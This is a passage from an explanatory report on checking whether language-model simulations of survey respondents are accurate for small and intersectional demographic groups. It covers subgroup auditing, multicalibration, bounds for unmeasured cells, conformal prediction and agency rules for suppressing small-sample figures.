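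Each claim has only about ten human ratings, about three of them from women, so the pattern across topics is more reliable than any single gap. That pattern suggests that human raters are most needed on divisive topics, where the choice of group most affects the decision.

Neumann and colleagues also propose checking that a model's rating for an average person falls between its ratings for men and women, a looser consistency check than the one Li and colleagues used. Only 12 of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt met this condition on at least 80% of claims. A developer could reject the other 84 without recruiting any respondents.

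### A fixed list or a search for the worst group

The calculations above need a list of cells written in advance. A researcher can instead search the data for the group with the largest error. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) introduced such a search, called subgroup auditing, for classifiers, which are systems that sort people into categories such as "approve" and "reject". The search covers every group in a chosen class defined by recorded attributes, such as all combinations of race, gender and age.

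To apply the auditing step to a simulation, a researcher trains a second model to predict the simulation's errors from demographic attributes alone. If the second model predicts overestimates for older Hispanic men, for example, the researcher calculates that group's actual error to see whether it is large. If demographic attributes don't predict the errors at all, no sizeable group in the class has a large error.

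Kearns and colleagues proved that auditing is essentially equivalent to weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that predicts better than chance when there may be no perfect rule. Under standard assumptions, any algorithm that solves this problem takes time that grows, in the worst case, faster than any fixed power of the number of attributes, even for simple combinations of attributes.

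Common methods such as logistic regression often work on real data but can miss a group. In the earlier example where errors of +10 and −10 points cancelled out, a regression with separate effects for race and gender would predict no error for anyone. With seven attributes, a researcher can avoid this by having a computer check each of the 105,839 groups. Surveys are limited much more by the shortage of human answers than by computing time.

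Subgroup auditing doesn't remove that shortage, because it multiplies each group's error by the group's share of the population:

violation = share of the population × size of the error

In a wave of 5,000 people, thirty Black Republicans make up 0.6% of the sample. When errors are weighted by a group's share of the sample, a 40-point error for them counts as 0.24 points, while a half-point error for women counts as 0.25. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that their definition allows an auditor to ignore very small groups, and say this is necessary for reliable estimates.

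Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced at about the same time, checks a predictor's probabilities instead of its yes/no decisions. Among the members of each group who receive a prediction of 70%, about 70% should say yes. Suppose a simulation gives half of a group an 80% chance of supporting a policy and the other half a 20% chance, while real support is 70% and 30%. The simulated group average of 50% is correct, but a multicalibration check would find a 10-point error at each level. The check could therefore catch simulations that exaggerate differences within a group.

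Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, show that for incompletely labelled data, the sampling error of such a check grows very slowly with the number of groups. If the same rate held for a survey, checking 105,839 groups at ten levels of prediction would need an error allowance only about 2.2 times as large as for one group. This does not resolve the shortage of respondents, because the measure averages each violation over the whole population, so errors in small groups again count for very little.

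### Passing because nobody looked

In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) object that weighting by group size lowers the standard for the groups that a fairness test should protect. If the tolerance is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the data can never fail the test, even if the system is wrong about every member.

Weighting by size also rewards a developer for not collecting data. Suppose a system is 15% accurate for one group and 85% accurate overall, a gap of 0.70. If the group makes up 1% of the data, the weighted violation is 0.007. If the developer collects more data from the group and its share rises to 20%, the weighted violation becomes 0.14, although the system is no worse.

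Himmelreich and colleagues propose applying the same minimum accuracy to every group and accounting for uncertainty separately. Their "optimist's" test passes a system unless the data show that it falls below the minimum for some group. Their "pessimist's" test passes it only if the data show that it meets the minimum for every group.

If the minimum accuracy is 70% and a group has 25 people, a set of digital twins fails the optimist's test if it matches 13 or fewer people's answers, and passes the pessimist's test if it matches 21 or more. Between 14 and 20, it passes the optimist's test but fails the pessimist's, so the result depends on who has the burden of proof. The pessimist's test gives developers a reason to recruit people from small groups, because a group with no data can't pass. But with thousands of groups, almost every simulation would fail it, so somebody still has to decide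 which groups to test.

### Recruiting from the worst group

Another rule is to recruit each new respondent from the group with the largest error so far. Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, use this rule to train models. At each step, their algorithm measures the model's error for every group on a fixed comparison sample, draws a new example from the group with the highest error and updates the model. They prove that, for a broad class of models, the worst-off group's error approaches the lowest possible level.

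The guarantee depends on the size of the smallest group's comparison sample, so the method can't compensate for a group with no respondents. A group that is inherently hard to predict can also take up nearly all the new data. Abernethy and colleagues suggest limiting this by mixing each group's data with data from the whole population. *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* (2021) calls some of their theoretical assumptions restrictive, but finds that their method and the paper's own alternative perform about equally well after sufficient tuning.

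The approach suits training better than validation. New training data can improve a model, but new human answers in a validation only make the estimate of its error more precise. Suppose the tolerance is 10 points, and one cell has an estimated error of 25 with a standard deviation of 3, while another has an estimated error of 8 with a standard deviation of 6. The first cell has almost certainly failed. The second has about a 37% chance of having an error above 10, so new respondents could change its result. Recruiting more people from the first cell would make sense only if the researcher planned to use their answers to repair the simulation.

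A researcher can also reserve some respondents for cells chosen at random. This gives a cell with a misleadingly good first result some chance of being checked again, and it lets the researcher test whether the stated uncertainty in the pooled estimates is generally too low.

### Does expected loss undervalue small minorities?

Weighting wrong decisions by the number of people they affect will usually put large groups first. A 5% chance of a wrong decision for a group of one million people affects 50,000 people in expectation, while a 50% chance for a group of 10,000 affects 5,000. The larger group would therefore get respondents first, even though members of the smaller group face ten times the risk.

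This follows from how the researcher defined the cost, and other definitions are possible. Himmelreich and colleagues defend a principle they call "minimal justice", under which groups that face injustice should get at least the same weight as others. A researcher could follow it by giving a wrong decision the same cost for every group, whatever its size. In the example, the smaller group would then come first.

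Another option is to guarantee some groups a minimum number of respondents. With 1,000 respondents, a researcher could reserve 97 for each of five named groups, enough for a margin of error of about 10 points, and allocate the other 515 where their answers would be most useful for decisions. The named groups would then be checked even if the pooled estimates wrongly suggest that their results are certain. There are too many intersections to guarantee a minimum for each one.

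### Who decides which groups matter?

An automated search can find only groups defined by attributes that somebody decided to record, so people still have to choose groups. Neumann and colleagues warn that leaving out an important group can invalidate their comparison between groups and an average person.

One answer is to choose the attributes that best predict opinions. Qin, Li and Cheng (2026), in *Restoring Heterogeneity in LLM-based Social Simulation*, used two models to simulate answers to a climate change survey of 594 Americans, and compared six sets of profile attributes. They measured the mismatch between simulated and human answers with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions.

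| Information in the profile | Average mismatch |
|---|---|
| Five demographic attributes | 4.65 |
| Demographics and 59 theory-based items | 2.76 |
| Demographics and 15 theory-based items | 1.10 |
| Four questions from an established climate survey | 0.90 |
| 15 items chosen by a machine-learning method | 0.63 |
| 15 questions from the established climate survey | 0.47 |

Using demographics alone gave the worst results, and adding 59 items gave worse results than adding 15. The 15 survey questions matched the overall distribution best, while the machine-selected items better reproduced the differences between groups. Qin and colleagues conclude that no set of attributes was best on every measure. All three test questions asked how favourably people viewed climate change, so it isn't surprising that other climate attitudes predicted the answers well.

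These results support using attitudes as well as demographics to find groups that a simulation gets wrong, but they don't show that demographic groups matter less. People who are doubtful about climate change may be the hardest to simulate, but a company that uses simulated raters to moderate racist content has a particular reason to check how well it simulates the people that content targets. Statistical analysis can estimate where errors are likely, but deciding how heavily to weigh errors about each group requires a judgement about what the organisation owes that group. Publishing those weights alongside the allocation of respondents would let members of the groups object to them.

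### Choosing cells after seeing the results

Choosing cells based on early results can also bias the final estimates. In the earlier example of a perfect simulation tested on 100 cells, the simulation appeared to be off by about 27 points in the worst cell, which had 25 people. If the researcher recruits 75 more people from that cell and averages all 100 answers, the simulation will still appear to be off by about 7 points, because a quarter of the answers are the ones that produced the original error by chance. Using only the 75 new people removes this bias but makes the estimate somewhat less precise.

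Researchers also can't be completely free to define groups after seeing the data. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect system looks unfair to the group made up of the people it got wrong, so they search only within a class of groups fixed in advance. For a survey, the class might include every combination of up to three recorded attributes, with a minimum number of people in each group.

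Ye and Yoganarasimhan avoid the problem by using past surveys to decide how many people to recruit from each cell. Because the new answers don't affect that decision, a bad prediction makes the estimates less precise but leaves their confidence intervals valid in large samples. Few past surveys include enough people from rare intersections for this to work, so a researcher will often need a first round of new data. The researcher can still publish the rule for choosing cells before that round begins, including the tolerance, the costs and the number of people to recruit for the second round.

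## What can be claimed about groups that nobody has measured?

No matter how a researcher divides a thousand respondents, most of the 21,600 cells in the earlier example will have none. A language model will still produce a figure for each of these unobserved cells, but there are no human answers to compare it with. However, the researcher can work out the range of possible values for each cell and how much each added assumption narrows that range.

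### Bounds from the parent group

Every cell belongs to larger groups that the survey has measured. Suppose 40% of one such parent group agree with a statement, and the cell makes up 70% of the parent. If everyone else in the parent agrees, they account for 30 of the 40 percentage points. The other 10 points come from the cell, so 10 ÷ 70, or 14%, of its members agree. If nobody else in the parent agrees, all 40 points come from the cell, so 40 ÷ 70, or 57%, of its members agree. The cell's real share must lie between 14% and 57%.

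With p as the share of the parent that agrees and s as the cell's share of the parent, the bounds are:

lowest = (p − (1 − s)) / s, or 0 if this is negative

highest = p / s, or 1 if this is more than 1

These bounds need no assumptions, though sampling noise in the parent's figure can shift them. They can show that a simulation is wrong even without any respondents from the cell. Here, a simulated share of 65% would be at least about 8 points too high.

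The bounds widen quickly as the cell gets smaller. The table shows them for a parent in which 40% agree.

| Cell's share of the parent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 44% |
| 70% | 14% | 57% |
| 50% | 0% | 80% |
| 8% | 0% | 100% |

A cell that makes up 8% of its parent group gets a useful bound only if the parent is nearly unanimous, with fewer than 8% or more than 92% agreeing. Intersectional cells are often smaller still. If a survey wave has 500 Black respondents and 2,000 Republicans, 30 Black Republicans make up 6% of the Black respondents and 1.5% of the Republicans. Assumption-free bounds are therefore uninformative for the cells where they are most needed, and any narrower claim about those cells rests on an assumption.

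Knowing the results for several parent groups may not help either. In *Partial Identification of Personalized Treatment Response with Trial-reported Analyses of Binary Subgroups*, Li, Litvin and Manski (2022) used the published results for 4,687 patients who took the diabetes drug empagliflozin. These results gave the rate of cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke by age, by sex and by blood sugar level, and all six rates were between 9.1% and 11.4%. But the possible range for the rate in each of the eight combinations, such as older women with high blood sugar, was still almost exactly 0 to 100%.

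The ranges were so wide partly because the article didn't give the number of patients in each combination, so any combination could have been tiny. If the three attributes were unrelated, the sizes could be calculated from the published shares. The rate could then be at most about 20% in the largest combination and 65% in the smallest.

### Limiting the size of interactions

One way to narrow the range is to assume a limit on the size of interactions. In an earlier example, adding the separate differences for young people and rural people predicted 55% support among young rural people. If the interaction is at most 10 points in either direction, their real support is between 45% and 65%. A simulated figure of 60% could then be anything from 5 points too low to 15 points too high. Sampling noise in the larger groups' answers would widen the range slightly.

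In the diabetes data, Li, Litvin and Manski assumed that the rates for any two combinations that differ in only one attribute are within 5 points of each other. This narrowed the eight ranges from about 100 points wide to between 7 and 14. For younger men with lower blood sugar, for example, the range became 6.0% to 13.3%. With a limit of 10 or 20 points, the upper bounds were still informative but most of the lower ones weren't. The researchers chose the limits to illustrate the method and don't claim that they are right for diabetes.

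Unlike partial pooling, a limit gives only a range, and no value inside the range counts as more likely than another.

A researcher can base the limit on cells with enough respondents to measure, but the other cells may have larger interactions than any found there. The American survey results that looked additive on average were still consistent with thousands of large interactions. *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification* (2025) studies a related problem and notes that the credibility of such assumptions depends on the context.

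The researcher can report how large an interaction would have to be to change the conclusion, instead of defending one limit on its size. If predicted support in a cell is 62%, the claim that a majority supports the policy holds unless a negative interaction lowers support by 12 points or more. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) strongly recommends routine sensitivity analysis when researchers draw conclusions about groups from aggregate figures.

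The limits on how much two groups differ can also be larger in one direction than the other. Manski (2021), in *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, gives the example of 50-year-old men with high blood pressure. Because Black men tend to face additional health disadvantages, one might assume that their risk of dying before 70 is at least as high as White men's, but no more than 20 percentage points higher. If the risk for White men were 30%, the range for Black men would be 30% to 50%.

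When support in two groups can differ only by a limited amount, asking even one person from one group can improve a decision about the other. Suppose an organisation should adopt a policy for a group only if most members support it, and the loss from a wrong choice is the distance between the group's support and 50%. With no information, either choice could lose up to 50 points. Now suppose the organisation follows the preference of one randomly chosen person from another group, whose support is within 10 points of the first group's. By Manski's formula, the largest possible average loss is then ¼ × (0.5 + 0.1)², or 9 points.

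### What zero out of twenty means

In some cells, none of the few respondents gave a particular answer, so its measured rate is zero, but the real rate may be higher. For example, if 14% of the people in a cell would call a chatbot reply harmful, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about 5% of the time.

For n people, the highest rate that is compatible with seeing no cases, at 95% confidence, is:

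highest rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

The approximation is called the rule of three. The exact limit is 45% for 5 people, 14% for 20 and 3% for 100. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 people.

The same rule applies to checking cells. Suppose a researcher picks 20 of the 21,600 cells at random, recruits enough people from each and finds that the simulation passes in all 20. Up to 14% of the cells, or about 3,000, could still fail. Even this weak conclusion would take more than 1,900 interviews, since a cell needs at least about 97 people to pass with a tolerance of 10 points. The cells must be chosen at random, because results from the 20 easiest cells to recruit would not limit how many of the others could fail.

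### When only the population counts are missing

Sometimes a researcher has an opinion estimate for every cell but doesn't know how many people each cell contains. MRP, the pollsters' pooling method, needs those counts, but a census may publish a table of age by education for each area and none that includes party. Marbach (2026), in *Bounding MrP*, uses the cell estimates from the regression to find the lowest and highest results possible for an area when the counts must be consistent with the published tables.

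In this invented example, half of a district's adults are young and 40% are Republicans, but nobody knows how many are both. Everyone else is a Democrat. The regression estimates these levels of support for a policy:

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 80% | 30% |
| Older | 60% | 20% |

Young Republicans could make up anywhere from 0% to 40% of the district. Support in the whole district is 54% if their share is 0% and 50% if it is 40%, so the bounds are only 4 points apart. If support among older Republicans were 10%, age would make the same 20-point difference in both parties, and support in the whole district would be 50% whatever the share of young Republicans.

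Interactions therefore widen the bounds. Marbach estimated support in four Swiss referendums across 26 cantons, without knowing how party combined with age, gender and education in each canton. The bounds were 1.6 percentage points wide on average, and 4.6 points when the regression allowed the effect of party to vary with the other three attributes.

These narrow ranges cover uncertainty about population counts, not about opinions that nobody measured. Marbach calculates sampling uncertainty separately, and neither calculation would show that the regression is badly wrong about a cell. If a researcher wants the opinion of Black Republicans alone and the regression treats them as one cell, the calculation uses no population counts, so the range has zero width however poor the estimate is.

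### Intervals that are right on average

Conformal prediction puts an interval around each prediction. The researcher fits a predictor to one part of the sample and measures its errors on another part, called the calibration sample. To get 90% intervals from 99 calibration errors, the researcher takes the 90th smallest and extends each new prediction by that amount in both directions. If the new people come from the same population as the calibration sample, the intervals will contain at least 90% of their real answers on average, even if the predictor is poor. For questions with fixed options, the method gives a set of options instead of an interval.

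The guarantee applies to the next person's answer, whereas validation usually checks the share of a group that gives each answer. The guarantee also holds only on average over the whole population, so it could still hold if every interval for a group making up 6% of the population were wrong, as long as about 96% of everyone else's were right.

*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (Rafe and Das, 2026) tested the method on 4,591 members of the American Trends Panel, divided into 12 groups by race and education. The task was to predict whether each person expected AI's impact to be very positive, very negative or one of three options in between. The best predictor was a standard machine-learning method, not a language model, and used 66 of each person's characteristics and other answers. Rafe and Das aimed for 90% coverage and repeated the test with 100 random divisions of the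 sample.

Overall coverage was 90.5%, but average coverage by group ranged from 86.7% for Black college graduates to 92.3% for "Asian/Other" people with some college education. The gap between the best and worst groups within a single repetition averaged 13.5 points.

Sampling noise could explain most of that gap. The smallest groups had only 30 to 50 people in each test sample. Even if coverage were 90% in all 12 groups, samples of these sizes would produce an average gap of about 12 points, and the observed gap before weighting was 11.5. The figure for Black college graduates comes from only 151 people, so it isn't firm evidence of a problem either. But the overall result can't rule out a problem, because these graduates are about 3% of the sample. Even if every one of their prediction sets were wrong, overall coverage would fall by only about 3 points.

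Calibrating each group separately guarantees the intended coverage within each group on average over repeated samples. But when Rafe and Das tried this, the gap grew from 13.5 to 14.7 points, because some groups had as few as 32 people for calibration. Pulling each group's threshold towards the overall one reduced the gap to 13.3 points, barely less than the original.

Separate calibration also requires a minimum group size. A 90% guarantee needs at least nine people from the group in the calibration data, and a 95% guarantee needs at least 19. With fewer, the prediction set must include every option, so the method provides no information about an unobserved cell. Even for the whole sample, the sets included 3.2 of the five options on average, so they weren't very informative.

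### No useful guarantee for every profile

A better algorithm can't fully solve this problem. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) discusses a proof that applies when profiles include a continuous measurement, such as exact income. If a method guarantees 90% coverage for every individual profile without assuming anything about the population, its intervals must have infinite average length for almost all such profiles. The sample almost never contains two people with exactly the same income, so without assumptions, other people's answers don't limit what a person with a particular income might say.

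Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker goal of 95% coverage for every possible subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population. A simple way to achieve this is to use intervals with 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the misses fell in one such subgroup, the intervals would miss for at most 5% of its members (0.5% ÷ 10%). But these intervals are much wider, and the researchers proved that no method can do substantially better. For subgroups as small as 1% of the population, the overall coverage would have to be 99.95%.

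These results apply to every subgroup that anyone could define. As with subgroup auditing, better guarantees are possible for a limited class of groups chosen in advance, such as the 12 in the Pew data, if each group has enough people.

Group averages have a similar limit. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) shows that assumption-free intervals for them can shrink towards zero width only if the effective number of profiles is smaller than the square of the sample size. For 5,000 respondents, that square is 25 million, far more than 21,600. Meeting this condition means the intervals can become narrow as the sample grows, but they may still be wide in any particular survey.

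### The teenagers missing from a synthetic panel

A cell can also seem to have simulated data when it has almost none. In Kim's Korean study, the survey's teenage band covered ages 10 to 19, but the profiles used to create the synthetic respondents included nobody under 19. All the synthetic "teens" were therefore 19, while only 75 of the 484 teenagers surveyed were that old.

The synthetic respondents created with EXAONE differed from real nineteen-year-olds by an average of 7.5 percentage points, compared with 12.9 points from real respondents aged 18 and under. These figures are rough because there were only 75 real nineteen-year-olds. But they suggest that much of the error came from simulating the wrong people, which a better language model wouldn't fix.

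The bounds from the start of this section also apply in reverse, from part of a group to the whole. Suppose nineteen-year-olds make up 15.5% of teenagers and 80% of them use a service. The share of all teenagers who use it could be anywhere from 12% to 97%, so even a perfect simulation of nineteen-year-olds would reveal very little about teenagers as a whole.

Kim missed the mismatch when preregistering the plan, although the documentation for the profiles was enough to find it. Kim recommends matching the age bands to the people in the source or excluding the cells that can't be matched. A researcher who writes new profiles can put any age in the prompt, but the simulation then extrapolates to people whom nobody has checked.

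### Official rules for small groups

Statistical agencies have long had to decide when a figure for a small group is too uncertain to publish. The US National Center for Health Statistics uses rules set out by Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*. The main ones are:

| Condition | Decision |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 30 people, or an effective sample size below 30 | withhold |
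| 95% confidence interval at least 30 points wide | withhold |
| Interval between 5 and 30 points wide, and more than 1.3 times the estimate | withhold |
| Interval between 5 and 30 points wide, and at most 1.3 times the estimate | publish |
| Interval no more than 5 points wide | publish |
| Nobody gave the answer, or everybody did | a reviewer decides, if the other conditions are met |

A sample of 30 Black Republicans with an effective sample size of 15 fails the first condition. If weighting did not reduce the effective sample size, the sample would pass, but if its answers were evenly split, the interval would be 37 points wide and it would fail the second condition. An evenly split group needs nearly 50 people to pass.

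The third condition applies mainly to rare answers. If 5 out of 100 people report something, the interval runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%. Its width is nearly twice the estimate, so the agency would withhold the figure.

A group can pass these rules and still be too small to validate a simulation, which takes about 97 people if the group is evenly split and the tolerance is 10 points. The sample size must include only real people, because simulated respondents could meet any minimum without adding evidence.

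Agencies also withhold figures to protect people's identities. The State of Oregon's *Small Numbers Reporting Guidelines* give both reliability and confidentiality as reasons, and use the example of people who speak a certain language and had an uncommon medical procedure. The Arkansas Department of Health's *Small Numbers Standards* (2025) generally require staff to withhold counts from one to nine and any rates calculated from them. According to NCDHHS's *What Is Data Suppression?*, some North Carolina programmes withhold counts below 50, while others set the threshold at 10 or 5.

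Confidentiality is less of a concern for simulated answers, unless the prompts contain details about real people, but it still applies to the human answers used for validation. A table showing how the only two respondents in a cell answered could identify them, even if the simulated sample is large.

### Options for an unmeasured cell

One option is to withhold the error estimate for an unmeasured group. The organisation should then usually stop using the simulation for that group too. If a company publishes no error figure for Black Republicans but still uses simulated Black Republicans to judge its chatbot's replies, it is relying on the unchecked figure without telling readers.

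A second option is to merge cells, which the Washington State Department of Health's *DOH Data Presentation for the Public* offers as an alternative to withholding small counts. Merging works best across an attribute that makes little difference to the answers. Combining income bands among Black Republicans may keep most of what is distinctive about them, but combining them with all Republicans makes them a tiny part of the result. The merged figure applies only to the merged group, because errors in its parts can cancel out. Combining several survey waves avoids this problem if opinions are stable, but adds few new people if the waves draw on the same panel.

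The third option is to report a range and the assumption behind it. For the young rural people in the earlier example, a report could give 45% to 65% if interactions are at most 10 points, and add that the survey sets no useful limit without that assumption. A statistical interval reported without its assumption can look more reliable than it is, as the low coverage in Kim's study showed.

If a high-stakes decision depends on where in the range the real figure lies, the organisation should ask real people from the group. If it can't reach enough of them, it should decide without the simulation, for example by choosing the policy that would do the least harm if the group's views are unfavourable.

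### Does withholding make small groups invisible?

Withholding figures for small groups can repeat the problem that Crenshaw described in the General Motors case. If a table omits every group with fewer than 30 respondents, most of the omitted groups will be intersectional, and readers may assume that the result for women or for Black adults also applies to Black women. Withholding figures can also reward an organisation for collecting little data, as weighting errors by group size can.

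Publishing a bad estimate can also harm a group. If a simulation puts Black Republicans' support for a policy at 85% when it is really 55%, publishing that figure may be worse than leaving the cell blank, because people who see a number have less reason to ask members of the group. Simulated figures are especially risky because a model can fill every cell, leaving no blanks to show which groups nobody has checked.

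The objection is strongest when an organisation removes the group from the table, but agencies often keep the row and withhold only the number. According to CDC's *Statistical reliability of estimates*, the federal report *Health, United States* replaces unreliable percentages with an asterisk. Under the rules described by Parker and colleagues, a footnote should explain why a figure is missing, and analysts may publish an unreliable estimate with a warning if they can justify it.

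For each cell, a validation report can also give the number of human respondents, the range that the data allow and the number of people needed for a proper check. With thousands of cells, most of a full table would be cells without a result, so the report should also give the share of the population in those cells. In the earlier invented example, that share was about 84%.

Replacing a group's estimate with an asterisk is still a poor outcome if the asterisk stays there for years. People making decisions about the group will probably use the overall average instead, which assumes that the group is no different from everyone else. If a decision can't wait, a wide range with a stated assumption is more useful than a withheld estimate. Otherwise, the list of withheld cells is a starting point for deciding whom to recruit next.
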